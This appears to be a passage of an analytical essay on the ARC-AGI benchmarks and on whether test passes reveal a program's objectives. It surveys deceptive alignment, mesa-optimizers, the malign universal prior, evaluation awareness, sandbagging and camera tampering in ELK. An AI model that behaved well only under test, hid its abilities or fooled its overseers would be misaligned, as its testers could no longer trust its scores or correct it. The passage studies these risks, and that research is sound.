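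ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but harder rules, which often combine several steps. People spend an average of about 30 seconds on a puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds on one from the second.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. In one of them, ls20, the player sees a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours. Games offer some or all of these controls: five keys, an undo button and a way to click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and isn't told what counts as winning.

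A sensible player might press each key once to see what moves, find out what blocks the way, and guess from the layout where to go. The first level of ls20 gives the player three lives, and pressing keys at random wins it once in 355 attempts. Later levels add complications. Except for some easy opening levels, the designers rejected any level that random play could win more than once in 10,000 tries.

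The designers also wanted every game to be different from the rest. They tested this with a version of description length. If one program could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

The score depends on how many actions the player uses. If $h$ is the human baseline for a level and $a$ is the number of actions the system took, the level's score is

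$$\min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

If people need 10 actions to complete a level, a system that needs 20 scores 25 per cent. The foundation stops a system after five times the human number of actions, so the lowest score for a completed level is 4 per cent. Later levels count for more. Thinking doesn't lower the score, because only moves that affect the game count as actions.

*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) explains that an earlier trial version ranked entries by the number of levels they completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. A single game could run for up to 96,000 steps. The two best entries searched for a winning combination by trying as many moves as they could, a strategy that scores almost nothing under the present formula.

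### What the human baseline means

The foundation paid members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game, and it could qualify only if at least two of the ten finished every level. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

So the claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games means that each game was solved by some people. A typical person who tried them all would probably fail quite a few. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a similar standard for ARC-AGI-2, in which each puzzle was solved by at least two people. On ARC-AGI-1, two testers scored 97 and 98 per cent.

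Most of the games are secret. The public can see 25, and a program that replays recorded human moves scores 100 per cent on those. Another 55 are semi-private and are used to test commercial models. These models run on their owners' computers, so testing them carries some risk of leaks. The last 55 are for a competition whose entries run without internet access. The secret games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

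The foundation made them different because secrecy alone had not protected the first two versions. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, until the hidden puzzles closely resemble ones it has practised. This is a higher-level version of Chollet's table. The foundation believes such training happened, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence includes a Gemini 3 model that used ARC's numbering of the colours when nobody had mentioned ARC or the numbering. The model had apparently recognised the test from its format. This is a mild case of evaluation awareness, a system's ability to tell that it is being tested.

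### The scores

Language models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose only from 0 per cent with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 per cent with GPT-4o in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. Late that year, a preview of OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with 172 times the compute.

o3 scored only 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24 per cent. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, lists 37.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 at $2.20 a puzzle, and 54 per cent at $30 a puzzle for a system that used Gemini 3 Pro to revise its answers repeatedly. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent, according to an ARC Prize figure that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC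 Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition, whose results came out on December 4, with an open-source system that runs offline and scored 91.25 per cent on the hidden puzzles.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose much faster. The best model at launch scored 0.5 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9 per cent less than six months later. The table gives results on the semi-private games with two kinds of *harness*, the software that shows the model each grid, stores its notes and carries out its moves.

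| Model | Reported | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | |

Mowshowitz had given 79 per cent for Fable 5.2 in November.

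With 55 games, these percentages are rough estimates of wider ability. Even if the games were a random sample from a larger pool, a system that was chosen before testing and won all 55 could still fail about 5 per cent of the pool.

### The model and its surrounding software

Under the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost at about $26,000 for the standard run, which scored 62.7 per cent, and about $19,000 for the adapted run, which scored 99.9 per cent. Remembering more raised the model's score and lowered the cost because it needed fewer moves.

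Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness with the higher figure. The foundation had warned against harnesses when it launched the test. It hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games, then tried them on other games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another game. Building in knowledge of the games the researchers had seen, which is Chollet's first way of buying skill, didn't help with the second game.

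OpenAI defends the adapted kind in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). No leading model had got past the first level of a game called cd82 with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels when its reasoning was retained. Chollet largely accepted the argument. In remarks quoted by The Decoder, he considers general-purpose settings fair if they were not developed for ARC-AGI-3, every customer can use them, and developers report the settings and the cost.

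This seems the right place to draw the line, because none of these models changes its weights while it plays, so anything it learns about a game has to be in its notes, files or retained reasoning. A model that has lost most of that learns less well, as a person with amnesia would. The adapted harness contains no advice about the games, and it isn't enough for a high score by itself, since GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3 per cent with a similar arrangement on the easier public games. The standard harness is still useful for comparing models from different companies on equal terms.

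Other harnesses are harder to classify. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues have a model write each game's rules as a program, compare the program's predictions with what happens in the game, and use the program to plan its moves. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13 to 95 per cent without any change to its weights. The method sounds general, but they reran games that scored below 80 and counted the better score, which inflates the result somewhat.

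In a program search, the candidate is everything that runs, including whatever stores its notes, so credit doesn't have to be divided among its parts. It matters only whether any part of the candidate contains information about the tests.

### Does a high score identify a general learner?

Some systems score respectably but are narrow. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small neural network trained from scratch on ARC puzzles for an hour and a half on one graphics card. It solved 44 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, far above GPT-4o's score on the hidden ones, but it can only solve ARC puzzles. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program search that solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without a neural network. Detectors for objects and other Core Knowledge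 guide the search, which takes 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle.

The highest scores in the competition also took a good deal of work aimed at the test. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 87.22 and 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboards for the two versions, and attributes these scores to many separate design and training choices. Part of each score therefore reflects Frieder's skill, as Chollet would predict.

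*PotARCin* (2026) raises a different concern about ARC-AGI-1, that a system could produce the right grid without having learned a rule it can reuse. In the falling-cells puzzle, a tester could check this by asking the system to apply the same rule to a larger grid, or to identify which of several new grids obey it. A system that had understood the rule should manage both, but ARC-AGI-1 includes neither test.

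*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that Chollet's definition of intelligence covers everything people mean by the word. It does accept that acquiring skills efficiently is one of the ways intelligence shows itself. Chollet himself offers the definition only as a useful guide for research and says that others may be valid too.

The foundation's best defence is that it uses the tests to find things that people do easily and AI systems can't, and replaces each version when systems catch up. It never meant a pass to certify that a system is a general learner. ARC-AGI has a good record of finding such gaps. Larger training runs barely raised scores on ARC-AGI-1, and the sudden rise with o3 reflected a real change in what language models could do. A system that scored 0.5 per cent on games that ordinary people can finish was certainly missing some ability. GPT-6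 Astra is not missing it, since it used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96 per cent of levels. But a general learner may need other abilities that these games don't test, and the foundation is already preparing ARC-AGI-4, which is about inventing new ideas, for early 2027.

### Tasks without an answer key

ARC-AGI contains only tasks whose results a computer can check. A puzzle has one correct grid, and a game signals when a level is over. Researchers call such tasks *verifiable*. Proving a theorem in Lean and writing a program that has a test suite are also verifiable tasks. Advising a government, running a school and deciding which scientific question deserves ten years of work are *open-ended* tasks. People can judge the results, but often only much later, and they may disagree.

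In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two kinds of task. *ARC-AGI-3* gives a reason to expect this, claiming that reasoning models can automate any field in which they have enough background knowledge and get exact feedback on whether they were right. With exact feedback, a developer can let a model practise millions of times without a human judge. If that is right, ARC-AGI's scores come from the kind of task AI does best, and their rise from 0.5 to 100 per cent is little evidence about how AI performs on the other kind.

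The games are slightly open-ended, because the player has to guess the goal. But the player can tell within minutes if the guess was right, by whether the level ends.

A program search has this limitation even with unlimited compute, because it has to score every candidate without human help. It can therefore select only for performance on tasks that can be checked automatically. The program it finds might also be good at open-ended work, but the search would not have selected for that.

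### If compute is free, why limit it?

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots every score against its cost, on the grounds that intelligence includes solving problems efficiently. On grid puzzles, a limit on compute mainly restricts brute force. Without a limit, a solver could run the naive search on the example grids. It would easily find the falling-cells rule, although in some programming languages it might return the top-row rule instead. If computing were free, the only reason to mark this solver down for its cost would be that nobody could run it on an ordinary computer.

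The limit on actions is different, because actions are how a player gets information about the game. Someone who doesn't know the rules can't simulate the game, so no amount of computing replaces pressing a key and seeing what happens. Between moves, a solver with unlimited compute could consider every possible set of rules without this counting against it in ARC-AGI-3, but every experiment would count. This makes ARC-AGI-3 one of the few existing tests that would still measure something about learning with unlimited compute.

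ARC-AGI would still be a bad target for an unlimited search. Suppose the search scored every program on the 55 semi-private games, and each game took 300 actions. One action, including a click on any of 4,096 cells, fits into 13 bits. A crammer, in Dobrev's sense, would need only about 27 kilobytes to store winning moves for all 55 games, and it would score 100 per cent. It would beat almost any real learner, because it uses no moves to find out how a game works. A crammer could also store the answers to the hidden grid puzzles. A full grid takes at most about 3,000 bits, so the answers to 240 puzzles would fit into 90 kilobytes.

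The search would find this crammer even if nobody leaked the games, because hiding a test set from people doesn't protect it from a search that uses it as a checker.

A preference for short programs might help a little. Dobrev's 2025 program, which considers every simple Turing machine that fits its experience, could well be shorter than 27 kilobytes. But it has no Core Knowledge and would probably need more moves than a person to work out that a group of coloured cells is an object. A search that ranked candidates by score would select the crammer.

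More games would fix this, but it would take about 55 million, drawn at random from one pool, to guarantee that the winner among all programs up to one megabyte has a failure rate below 10 per cent. This figure comes from the bound for candidates that pass every test. The foundation's studio had people try 414 games and kept 135. A computer could generate millions, but a candidate could then exploit the generator, as in Dobrev's exam. The foundation's games are hard to prepare for because people invented each one separately, which is also why there are so few.

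## Programs that pass the test for the wrong reason

A program that has only memorized answers fails as soon as it is tested in a world it has no answers for. It is harder to catch a program that can learn but does well on the tests because a high score serves some purpose of its own. Such a program has the ability being tested, so more tests of that ability won't expose it.

Two arguments suggest that a search could select such a program. One is about the shortest programs that fit a body of data, and the other is about selecting programs by performance in general.

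### Reasoners inside short programs

In a 2016 blog post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that Solomonoff's universal prior is "malign". *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument at length. The universal prior gives shorter programs more weight, regardless of how long they run, so a short program can have a high weight even if it simulates a whole universe for billions of years. Intelligent beings may evolve in that universe, and the program's output may depend on what they do.

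For example, one program simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, prints a digit every hour: 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. People could control that output by moving iron. The program is long, so it has hardly any weight, but beings in a simpler universe might control the output of a program with much more weight.

The first of the argument's four premises is that some very short programs contain intelligent beings. Xu's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a simple rule about their neighbours. Xu estimates about 4 bytes for the rule in a favourable language, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and 2 for an instruction for reading the output. Allowing for error, Xu suggests a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The 8 bytes are a guess, since nobody has found a starting pattern that produces life of any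 kind.

The second premise is that some of these beings would want to influence predictions elsewhere. They could discover that their physics is simple and infer that anyone predicting with the universal prior gives a lot of weight to programs containing them. If they care about what happens in other universes, they have a reason to use that weight to influence predictions, such as one that will decide which program somebody runs next.

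Third, they would have to predict well, since a program that prints one wrong bit no longer fits the data. With no limit on running time, they could simulate many universes, look for places where somebody relies on such predictions, and copy the data from there. They would print the right answer until an important decision came up, then print whatever suited them.

The last premise is that their program is shorter than the one that simulates our universe and reads off the data directly. The lengths below are invented.

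| Part of the program | Honest program | Program with reasoners |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state of the universe | 500 bits | 450 bits |
| Where and how to read the output | 300 bits | 200 bits |
| The beings decide to try this | | 10 bits |
| Which prediction they are targeting | | 40 bits |
| Total | 800 bits | 700 bits |

The honest program needs more bits to read the output because it has to locate and decode data from something like a camera, stored on one disk on one planet. The beings can write their output wherever it is easiest to read. The last two rows cover the chance that they try at all (about one in a thousand) and the choice among roughly a trillion predictions they would like to influence.

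With these numbers, the program with reasoners has $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) times the weight of the honest one. No observation can change that ratio as long as both programs print the same bits. But another 100 bits anywhere in the right-hand column would cancel the advantage, and nobody knows how to calculate the values in any of these rows.

An honest program could also save bits by searching simulated universes for important predictions and printing the real data it finds there, without any beings choosing what to print. A defender of the argument can reply that the beings would deliberately build something easy for a short program to find, whereas nobody has arranged the important data that way. This reply has some force but doesn't settle which program is shorter.

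### Objections and replies

A preference for short programs gave some protection in Dobrev's exam, because a program that predicts honestly and then switches seems to require more code than one that never switches. Xu replies that here no line of the program contains the switch. The program contains only the laws of a universe, and the beings who evolve in it plan the switch themselves.

Another objection is that different beings would want different things, so their influence might cancel out. Xu answers that a program's weight falls so quickly with its length that one universe may dominate. If that universe's program is 20 bits shorter than the next shortest, it has about a million times the weight.

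*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?* (nostalgebraist, 2024) raises a more serious difficulty. No computer can calculate the universal prior, so the beings could never find anyone using it in a universe they can simulate. They could find people using a practical substitute, but a practical method would favour fast programs, and a program that has to simulate galaxies before it prints anything is extremely slow. The beings would therefore influence only a prior that nobody uses.

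A comment on the post compares the beings to one of ten experts advising a government. The expert can guess how the government will weigh the advice without building a copy of the government. nostalgebraist answers that an approximation can be wrong about the main effect as well as the details. For example, the layer of air next to an aeroplane wing is very thin, but a model that leaves it out gets the forces on the wing wrong.

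Unlimited compute weakens part of this objection, because the owner of Yitz's laptop would not need to avoid slow programs during the search. But the owner wants the winning program to run on an ordinary computer, and a time limit that such a computer can meet rejects every program that simulates a universe in full. A milder penalty for slowness might not exclude these programs. If each doubling of running time counts as one bit, as in Levin's measure, a 100-bit advantage makes up for running $10^{30}$ times slower.

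Wyeth (2025) had been sceptical of the argument but takes it more seriously in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*. Solomonoff's method looks for the shortest explanation of a stream of data, without assuming that a computer somewhere in the world is doing the predicting. An explanation therefore needs extra bits to account for why the data come from a decision-maker's sensors and not from, say, the inside of a star. The program with reasoners can leave out most of those bits, because the reasoners would only be interested in decision-makers.

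Wyeth still guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice. The other universe has to be simple, produce life fairly early, and have enormous spare computing power, and its inhabitants have to care a lot about universes they will never see. The hypothesis that they are about to interfere also loses weight each time an important moment passes without interference.

In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one participant defends a version of Solomonoff's method that limits program length and running time, arguing that it has a similar bound on its total prediction error. Another replies that a program with goals can wait and make its wrong prediction when that helps it most. Both points are correct. A bound on the total is reassuring when the method makes a million predictions and none matters much, but much less so when one of them decides whether a country goes to war.

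### How much depends on the universal prior?

Choosing a safe programming language would not remove the problem. Xu imagines a version of Python that ignores every letter outside quotation marks unless the programmer types it ten times. The shortest way to write nearly any program in this language is to put ordinary Python inside quotation marks and pass it to Python's command for running text as code. If the new language had safety features that Python lacks, the shortest programs would bypass them.

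In a review of Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy argues that the danger could arise outside Solomonoff's method, in any system that prefers simple explanations, treats its own observations as the thing to explain, and reasons well enough to study which kinds of universe produce intelligent life. Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes the case without short programs. He imagines a superintelligent oracle that always tries to predict honestly and is asked how a war with some aliens would turn out. By any normal calculation, humanity would win. But the oracle also considers whether it is in a simulation whose makers could decide what it observes next, and that possibility could change its honest answer.

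These versions require a candidate with very strange beliefs about its situation. If the search selected such a candidate, its prediction could be wrong even if it had no goals of its own and was trying to be accurate.

### Selecting a program with its own objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) raises a similar concern that doesn't involve other universes. An *optimizer* is a system that searches for whatever scores well by some objective. A program search is an optimizer whose objective is the test score. The program it selects may also be an optimizer, with an objective that nobody chose. Hubinger and colleagues call such a program a *mesa-optimizer*.

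Their main reason to expect this is that optimizers are compact. Suppose candidate programs must solve a million mazes, each with a route of 100 turns. Storing every route at two bits a turn takes 25 megabytes, while a program that searches any maze for a route might take a few hundred bytes. A selection process that favors short programs will therefore select the search program.

A program that searches for routes needs a goal. If every maze in the tests has a green exit, a program whose goal is to reach the exit and one whose goal is to reach something green earn the same score. The tester might select the second and not notice until it runs in a maze with another green object, such as a plant.

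The worrying case is deceptive alignment, in which a program has an objective unrelated to the tester's but understands what the tester wants. In *Deceptive Alignment*, Hubinger and colleagues suggest that such a program might learn that the training process will modify it if it scores poorly. Scoring well then helps preserve its objective. A program search doesn't modify the candidates, but it discards those with low scores, which gives such a program the same reason to do well.

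In the discussion of *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?*, Christiano distinguishes these two failures. The program that looks for green things pursues a goal that happens to produce a good score. The other program pursues a goal that a good score helps it reach, such as still being in use next year. Testing on a wider range of mazes can catch the first program but is much less likely to catch the second, because a program that understands why its score matters will aim for a good score in the new mazes too.

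The second kind needs goals that extend beyond the test and enough understanding of its situation to see that the score matters. Wheaton argues in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that neither is likely to appear while a language model is learning to predict text, and that they are also unlikely to appear later in a dangerous order. This argument depends on how training unfolds, so it applies less to an exhaustive search, which tries every program up to the length limit whether or not training would have produced it.

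The result of that search depends on which program it selects when several pass. *How likely are malign priors over objectives?* discusses the same issue in machine learning, where the biases of the training process decide between models that behave identically, and agrees that researchers don't understand those biases well. In the naive search, the biases are at least explicit, because somebody has written down how much a program's length and speed count.

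### Would the smallest program be honest?

Christiano suspected that selecting strictly for programs that do little computation would solve the problem. In *Open question*, he puts the idea in terms of Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates without loops. Each gate runs only once, so a small circuit can do only a little computation.

Suppose a circuit uses 10,000 gates to solve a problem and another 500 to work out whether doing so serves the circuit's goals. During the tests, the 500 gates always output "yes". Replacing them with a fixed "yes" gives a smaller circuit that passes the same tests and can never decide against solving the problem. So the smallest circuit shouldn't contain such reasoning.

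This is hard to prove in general. The two parts of a circuit may be so entangled that no efficient method could separate them. An exhaustive search would find the smallest circuit by trying them all, so it wouldn't need to separate the parts, but the tester would still want a proof that the smallest circuit is safe.

Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argues that it may not be. The argument has four steps:

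1. Take a set of tasks for which the smallest circuit first learns a policy from material in the task and then runs that policy. "Classify this image, given these labelled examples" might be one.
2. Suppose that on at least one of these tasks, the policy it learns is deceptive.
3. Combine all the tasks into one large task, which starts at random in one of them.
4. The smallest circuit for the large task has to meet the same requirement as before, so it is the same circuit, and it sometimes runs a deceptive policy.

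Selecting for the smallest circuit doesn't make the policies it learns small. The simplest way to find a good policy may be to take the first one that works, even if it contains unnecessary reasoning.

As a comment on Hubinger's post points out, the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive" and would work for any other property. The proof shows that if the problem occurs somewhere in a set of tasks, it also occurs in a single task. Step 2 assumes that the problem occurs at all.

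Another comment questions step 1 on the grounds that people learn when they don't already know a good policy, and a circuit with the policy built in would not need to learn it. Hubinger answers that built-in policies take up more gates with every additional task, while a learning procedure stays the same size, so with enough tasks, learning must take fewer gates.

Someone searching for a general learner can't avoid step 1, because the tests are meant to find a program that learns. Even if the selected learning algorithm has no objective of its own, a model it later trains might have one, so a guarantee about the algorithm would have to cover everything it learns.

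Researchers call this *forwarding* the guarantee. A later commenter on *Open question* accepts Hubinger's argument as a reasonably convincing "no" to the original question, but suggests that if people knew a safe and competitive way to search, they could reward a candidate for using the same method whenever it searches internally. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* considers several proposals for forwarding and includes an appendix on one that failed.

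Favouring faster programs may still reduce deception, though it doesn't guarantee its absence. According to *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!* (2022), deceptive planning takes computation, so training that favours programs that compute less may select fewer deceptive ones. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) argues that a well-tuned penalty on computation could largely prevent deception that arises because the simplest objectives are the wrong ones. It treats separately the deception that arises when a system picks up a wrong objective early in training and then protects it. An exhaustive search tests finished programs, so this second kind can't develop during the search, though a learner it selects might develop it later in its own training.

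### Does ordinary training select for inner search?

Most current AI systems are trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers in a fixed-size network a little at a time to reduce its errors. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022) argues that the compactness argument hardly applies to gradient descent. In the title, "search" means evaluating many candidate answers before returning the best.

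Searching is a compact way to solve a problem only if computation is unlimited. One of the shortest sorting programs shuffles a list at random until it is in order, which takes far too long for all but very short lists. A network has a fixed amount of computation, for example 50 sequential steps of 100 million multiplications each. Any steps it uses to compare candidate answers can't be used for a better direct rule. According to the post, gradient descent should therefore produce large collections of direct rules more often than internal searches.

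The argument allows for exceptions. Randomly generated mazes may have no shortcut, so a network might learn to search them. A system can also pursue a goal without comparing candidates, as a thermostat does when it reacts to the difference between the actual and desired temperature. The argument therefore covers only optimizers that compare candidates, and it doesn't rule out learned goals.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects to the definition. People solving problems spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies and evaluate few complete solutions, yet they are good at finding ways to reach many different goals. If this kind of general problem-solving makes a learned objective dangerous, the number of candidate solutions the system evaluates doesn't matter much. This seems right here, since a general learner has to solve problems nobody prepared it for, whatever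 its internal method.

The reply about gradient descent also offers little reassurance about the naive search. The naive search selects directly for compactness because it picks the shortest passing program, and Hubinger and colleagues' argument is strongest under that condition. A strict time limit makes the naive search more like gradient descent, because the winning program must then use computation sparingly.

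### When a pass stops being evidence

A test tells the tester something about a candidate's objective only if candidates with the wrong objective are less likely to pass. Suppose a candidate either has the intended objective, in which case it always passes, or has another objective and passes as a means to it. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{intended}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{other}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{1}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{other})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{intended})}{P(\text{other})}.$$

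Suppose a candidate has an objective other than the intended one and misjudges what the tester wants in one test out of ten. Its chance of passing 50 tests is only about 0.5 per cent, so if a candidate of this ability passes them all, the odds that it has the intended objective rise by a factor of 194. A more capable candidate with the wrong objective might misjudge only one test in a thousand. Its chance of passing all 50 would be 95 per cent, so a pass on all of them would raise the odds by a factor of just 1.05. If the candidate would never misjudge a test, the factor is exactly 1, and even 55 billion passes would leave the odds unchanged.

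The same perfect score can be good evidence about a weak candidate's objective but almost no evidence about a strong candidate's. This doesn't contradict the statistical bounds on testing, which limit how often the winner fails on tests from the same pool. A candidate that does well as a means to another goal has a low failure rate on that pool, but it may behave differently once its score no longer matters.

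A high score is still good evidence of ability, because a program can't do better than it is able to except by luck. If it learns 1,000 unfamiliar games from fresh random worlds, it can learn such games, whatever its reason for doing so. A low score is harder to interpret, because a capable program might have a reason to hide what it can do.

A tester therefore has to verify ability and intentions separately. Behaviour in tests is enough to verify ability, at least for the kinds of task in the tests. To verify intentions, the tester needs evidence that a candidate couldn't produce simply by choosing to behave well, such as a proof about its behaviour on every input or an understanding of how it works. A user who checks every answer, as in Levin search, doesn't need to verify intentions.

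### Recognising a test

A pass can also be weaker evidence if the candidate can tell tests from real use (evaluation awareness), because it may behave differently in the two. The Gemini 3 model that used ARC's colour numbering unprompted had apparently recognised the test from its format.

Deceptive alignment would require a model to recognise tests, but recognising a test doesn't show that a model has a hidden objective. A person who knows they are taking a driving test may also drive carefully the next day.

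## Search against design and whether trust requires understanding

Test results show little about why a program behaves well. Engineers can often explain why the things they build work, because they chose each part for a reason, but nobody chose the parts of a program found by search. In *Search versus design*, Flint (2020) argues that people need to know how a complicated product works before they can trust it, and that search doesn't give them this knowledge.

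### A network that sorts

Flint imagines needing a program that sorts lists of whole numbers, without knowing any sorting method. A single wrong output would kill many people. Flint could write the program from scratch in Python or train a neural network to sort.

Sorting suits a network unusually well because Flint knows exactly what a sorted list is, can generate unlimited examples, and understands the full range of possible inputs. But Flint wouldn't use the trained network even if it passed every test, because it might fail on longer lists or larger numbers than the tests included.

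Before trusting the network, Flint would examine the numbers in each layer, watch how examples pass through, and write short pieces of code that describe what larger and larger parts of the network do. If together these pieces described the whole network, Flint could then check whether the method they describe always sorts correctly.

For sorting, a short program can check that each output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input, and can fall back on a slow but obvious method whenever the network makes a mistake. The user then has to understand only the short program, which is easier than understanding the network. As with Levin search, this works only for problems whose answers can be checked quickly.

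### Parts with an accurate account

Flint defines *search* as specifying an objective, evaluating many possible products and picking the one that scores highest. *Design* means building something from materials the builder understands. In Flint's terms, both involve *construction*, which is putting parts together until something works, but only design involves *factorization*, which is rearranging the result into parts that each have a short description.

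Programmers who use the database software Postgres think of it as a set of tables to which they add rows. This account omits nearly everything that happens in the computer's memory, but it is accurate in Flint's sense because relying on it doesn't lead to harm or surprises. Flint calls a part together with a simple, accurate account of it an *abstraction layer*. A car and its engine both consist of such layers. A network that tells cats from dogs has a simple account as a whole (a picture goes in and a label comes out), but nobody can give one for each of its parts.

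A simple explanation of how a system works can be inaccurate. Flint describes medical networks that researchers trained so that a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, would approximate their answers. On one task, the tree and the network disagreed in 10 to 15 per cent of cases, and in those cases the tree doesn't help explain what the network did. Even when they agree, the network may reach its answer in a completely different way.

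Designers get their explanations wrong too. While writing a small software tool, Flint received an error message that normally means a login problem, and spent some time on the login code. The message actually meant the project didn't exist. Flint discovered this by running the code with different project names, so this design work depended on testing as well as understanding.

Flint expects search to produce tangled programs because most programs are tangled. Someone reading through every valid Python program would take a very long time to reach one that a software company would accept, and searching for high scores doesn't favor such programs. Favoring short programs doesn't help much, because a short program can still be hard to understand. People easily follow complicated social situations but struggle with the much shorter definition of a ring in abstract algebra.

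Flint concludes that black-box testing is enough only for simple products. To approve an aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration relies on the manufacturer's description of each subsystem and how it works, as well as on tests.

### Drugs and other people

This conclusion seems too strong. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and nobody could explain how it relieves pain until John Vane did in 1971. Until then, doctors relied on what happened to their patients. A tablet is simple, but its effects depend on the human body, which Flint lists among things people don't fully understand.

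Doctors have other evidence that makes a drug trial informative. Every tablet contains the same molecule, the patients in the trial resemble later patients, and doctors continue to report side effects after the drug is on sale. A trial can mislead when later patients differ from those tested. Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957, caused severe birth defects. Its maker had missed this danger because it hadn't tested the drug's effects on unborn children.

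A molecule also can't recognise a trial or behave well to pass it. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit with no connection to the ARC-AGI tests, makes a related point in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. People can safely learn about nature from samples because nothing has optimised nature to look good to them, whereas training optimises a model to look good to people and may even optimise it to fool them.

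People are a harder case for Flint, because they can recognise a test and hide their intentions, and nobody understands brains well enough to check. An employer hiring an accountant relies on other evidence. Experience with other accountants is some guide to this one, because people are similar enough. Former employers can describe how the accountant behaved over many years, and the risk of prison discourages theft. Companies also pay auditors, because some accountants steal anyway.

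A tester who can't understand a program found by enumeration lacks most of the evidence that people normally use in place of understanding. The program has no past employers, no career to lose, and nothing like the shared biology that helps us predict one person's behavior from another's. The tester does have some advantages over an employer, such as being able to copy the program and run it from the same starting point in any situation someone can specify.

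### Information that a test can't reward

The tester could ask the candidate to explain itself, but the answer might be worthless because of what Paul Christiano calls *inaccessible information*. Information is accessible if people can check it directly, or if a model trained on things they can check would also report it correctly. For example, people can check a model's predictions of what Alice will say by waiting for her to speak, but they can't check its reports of what she is thinking, even if it uses a detailed picture of her thoughts to predict her words.

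Suppose people had invented machine learning but didn't know Newton's laws. They could train a model to predict the positions of the planets, and the model would probably learn to use something like the law of gravity. They might then train it to describe the law in words. But they couldn't compare its description with the truth, so they could only reward descriptions that were short and sounded right, which might teach the model to give convincing descriptions even when they were wrong.

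*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a more dangerous version. A model predicts what cameras will show, and a planner chooses actions that lead to good-looking pictures. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model may contain information about the tampering, but nobody knows how to train it to report such information reliably.

Some inaccessible information may not exist. For example, there may be no single correct answer to what Alice is thinking, in which case people can only ask for a useful answer. But there is a correct answer to whether somebody has tampered with a camera.

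Flint wants to automate design, so that a computer produces each product together with an accurate account of how it works. An exhaustive search could generate programs and explanations in pairs, but if people scored the explanations, the search would find the most persuasive one, whether or not it was true. A formal proof of correctness avoids this problem because a computer can check it.

### Can design compete?

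Christiano once described the alternative to search as hoping to find some other way to produce powerful AI. Flint found this strange, since people have designed aeroplanes, phones and microwaves without blind search. Christiano replied that this record was a good reason for hope, but that in AI, search was far ahead of design and there were no competitive designs to imitate.

Many systems combine search and design. In AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, people designed the procedure that looks ahead through possible moves, and training produced the network that judges positions. MuZero, its successor, also learns a model of the game instead of using rules that people wrote. A participant in the discussion noted that MuZero does only somewhat better than AlphaZero, so designing some parts by hand may reduce performance only slightly.

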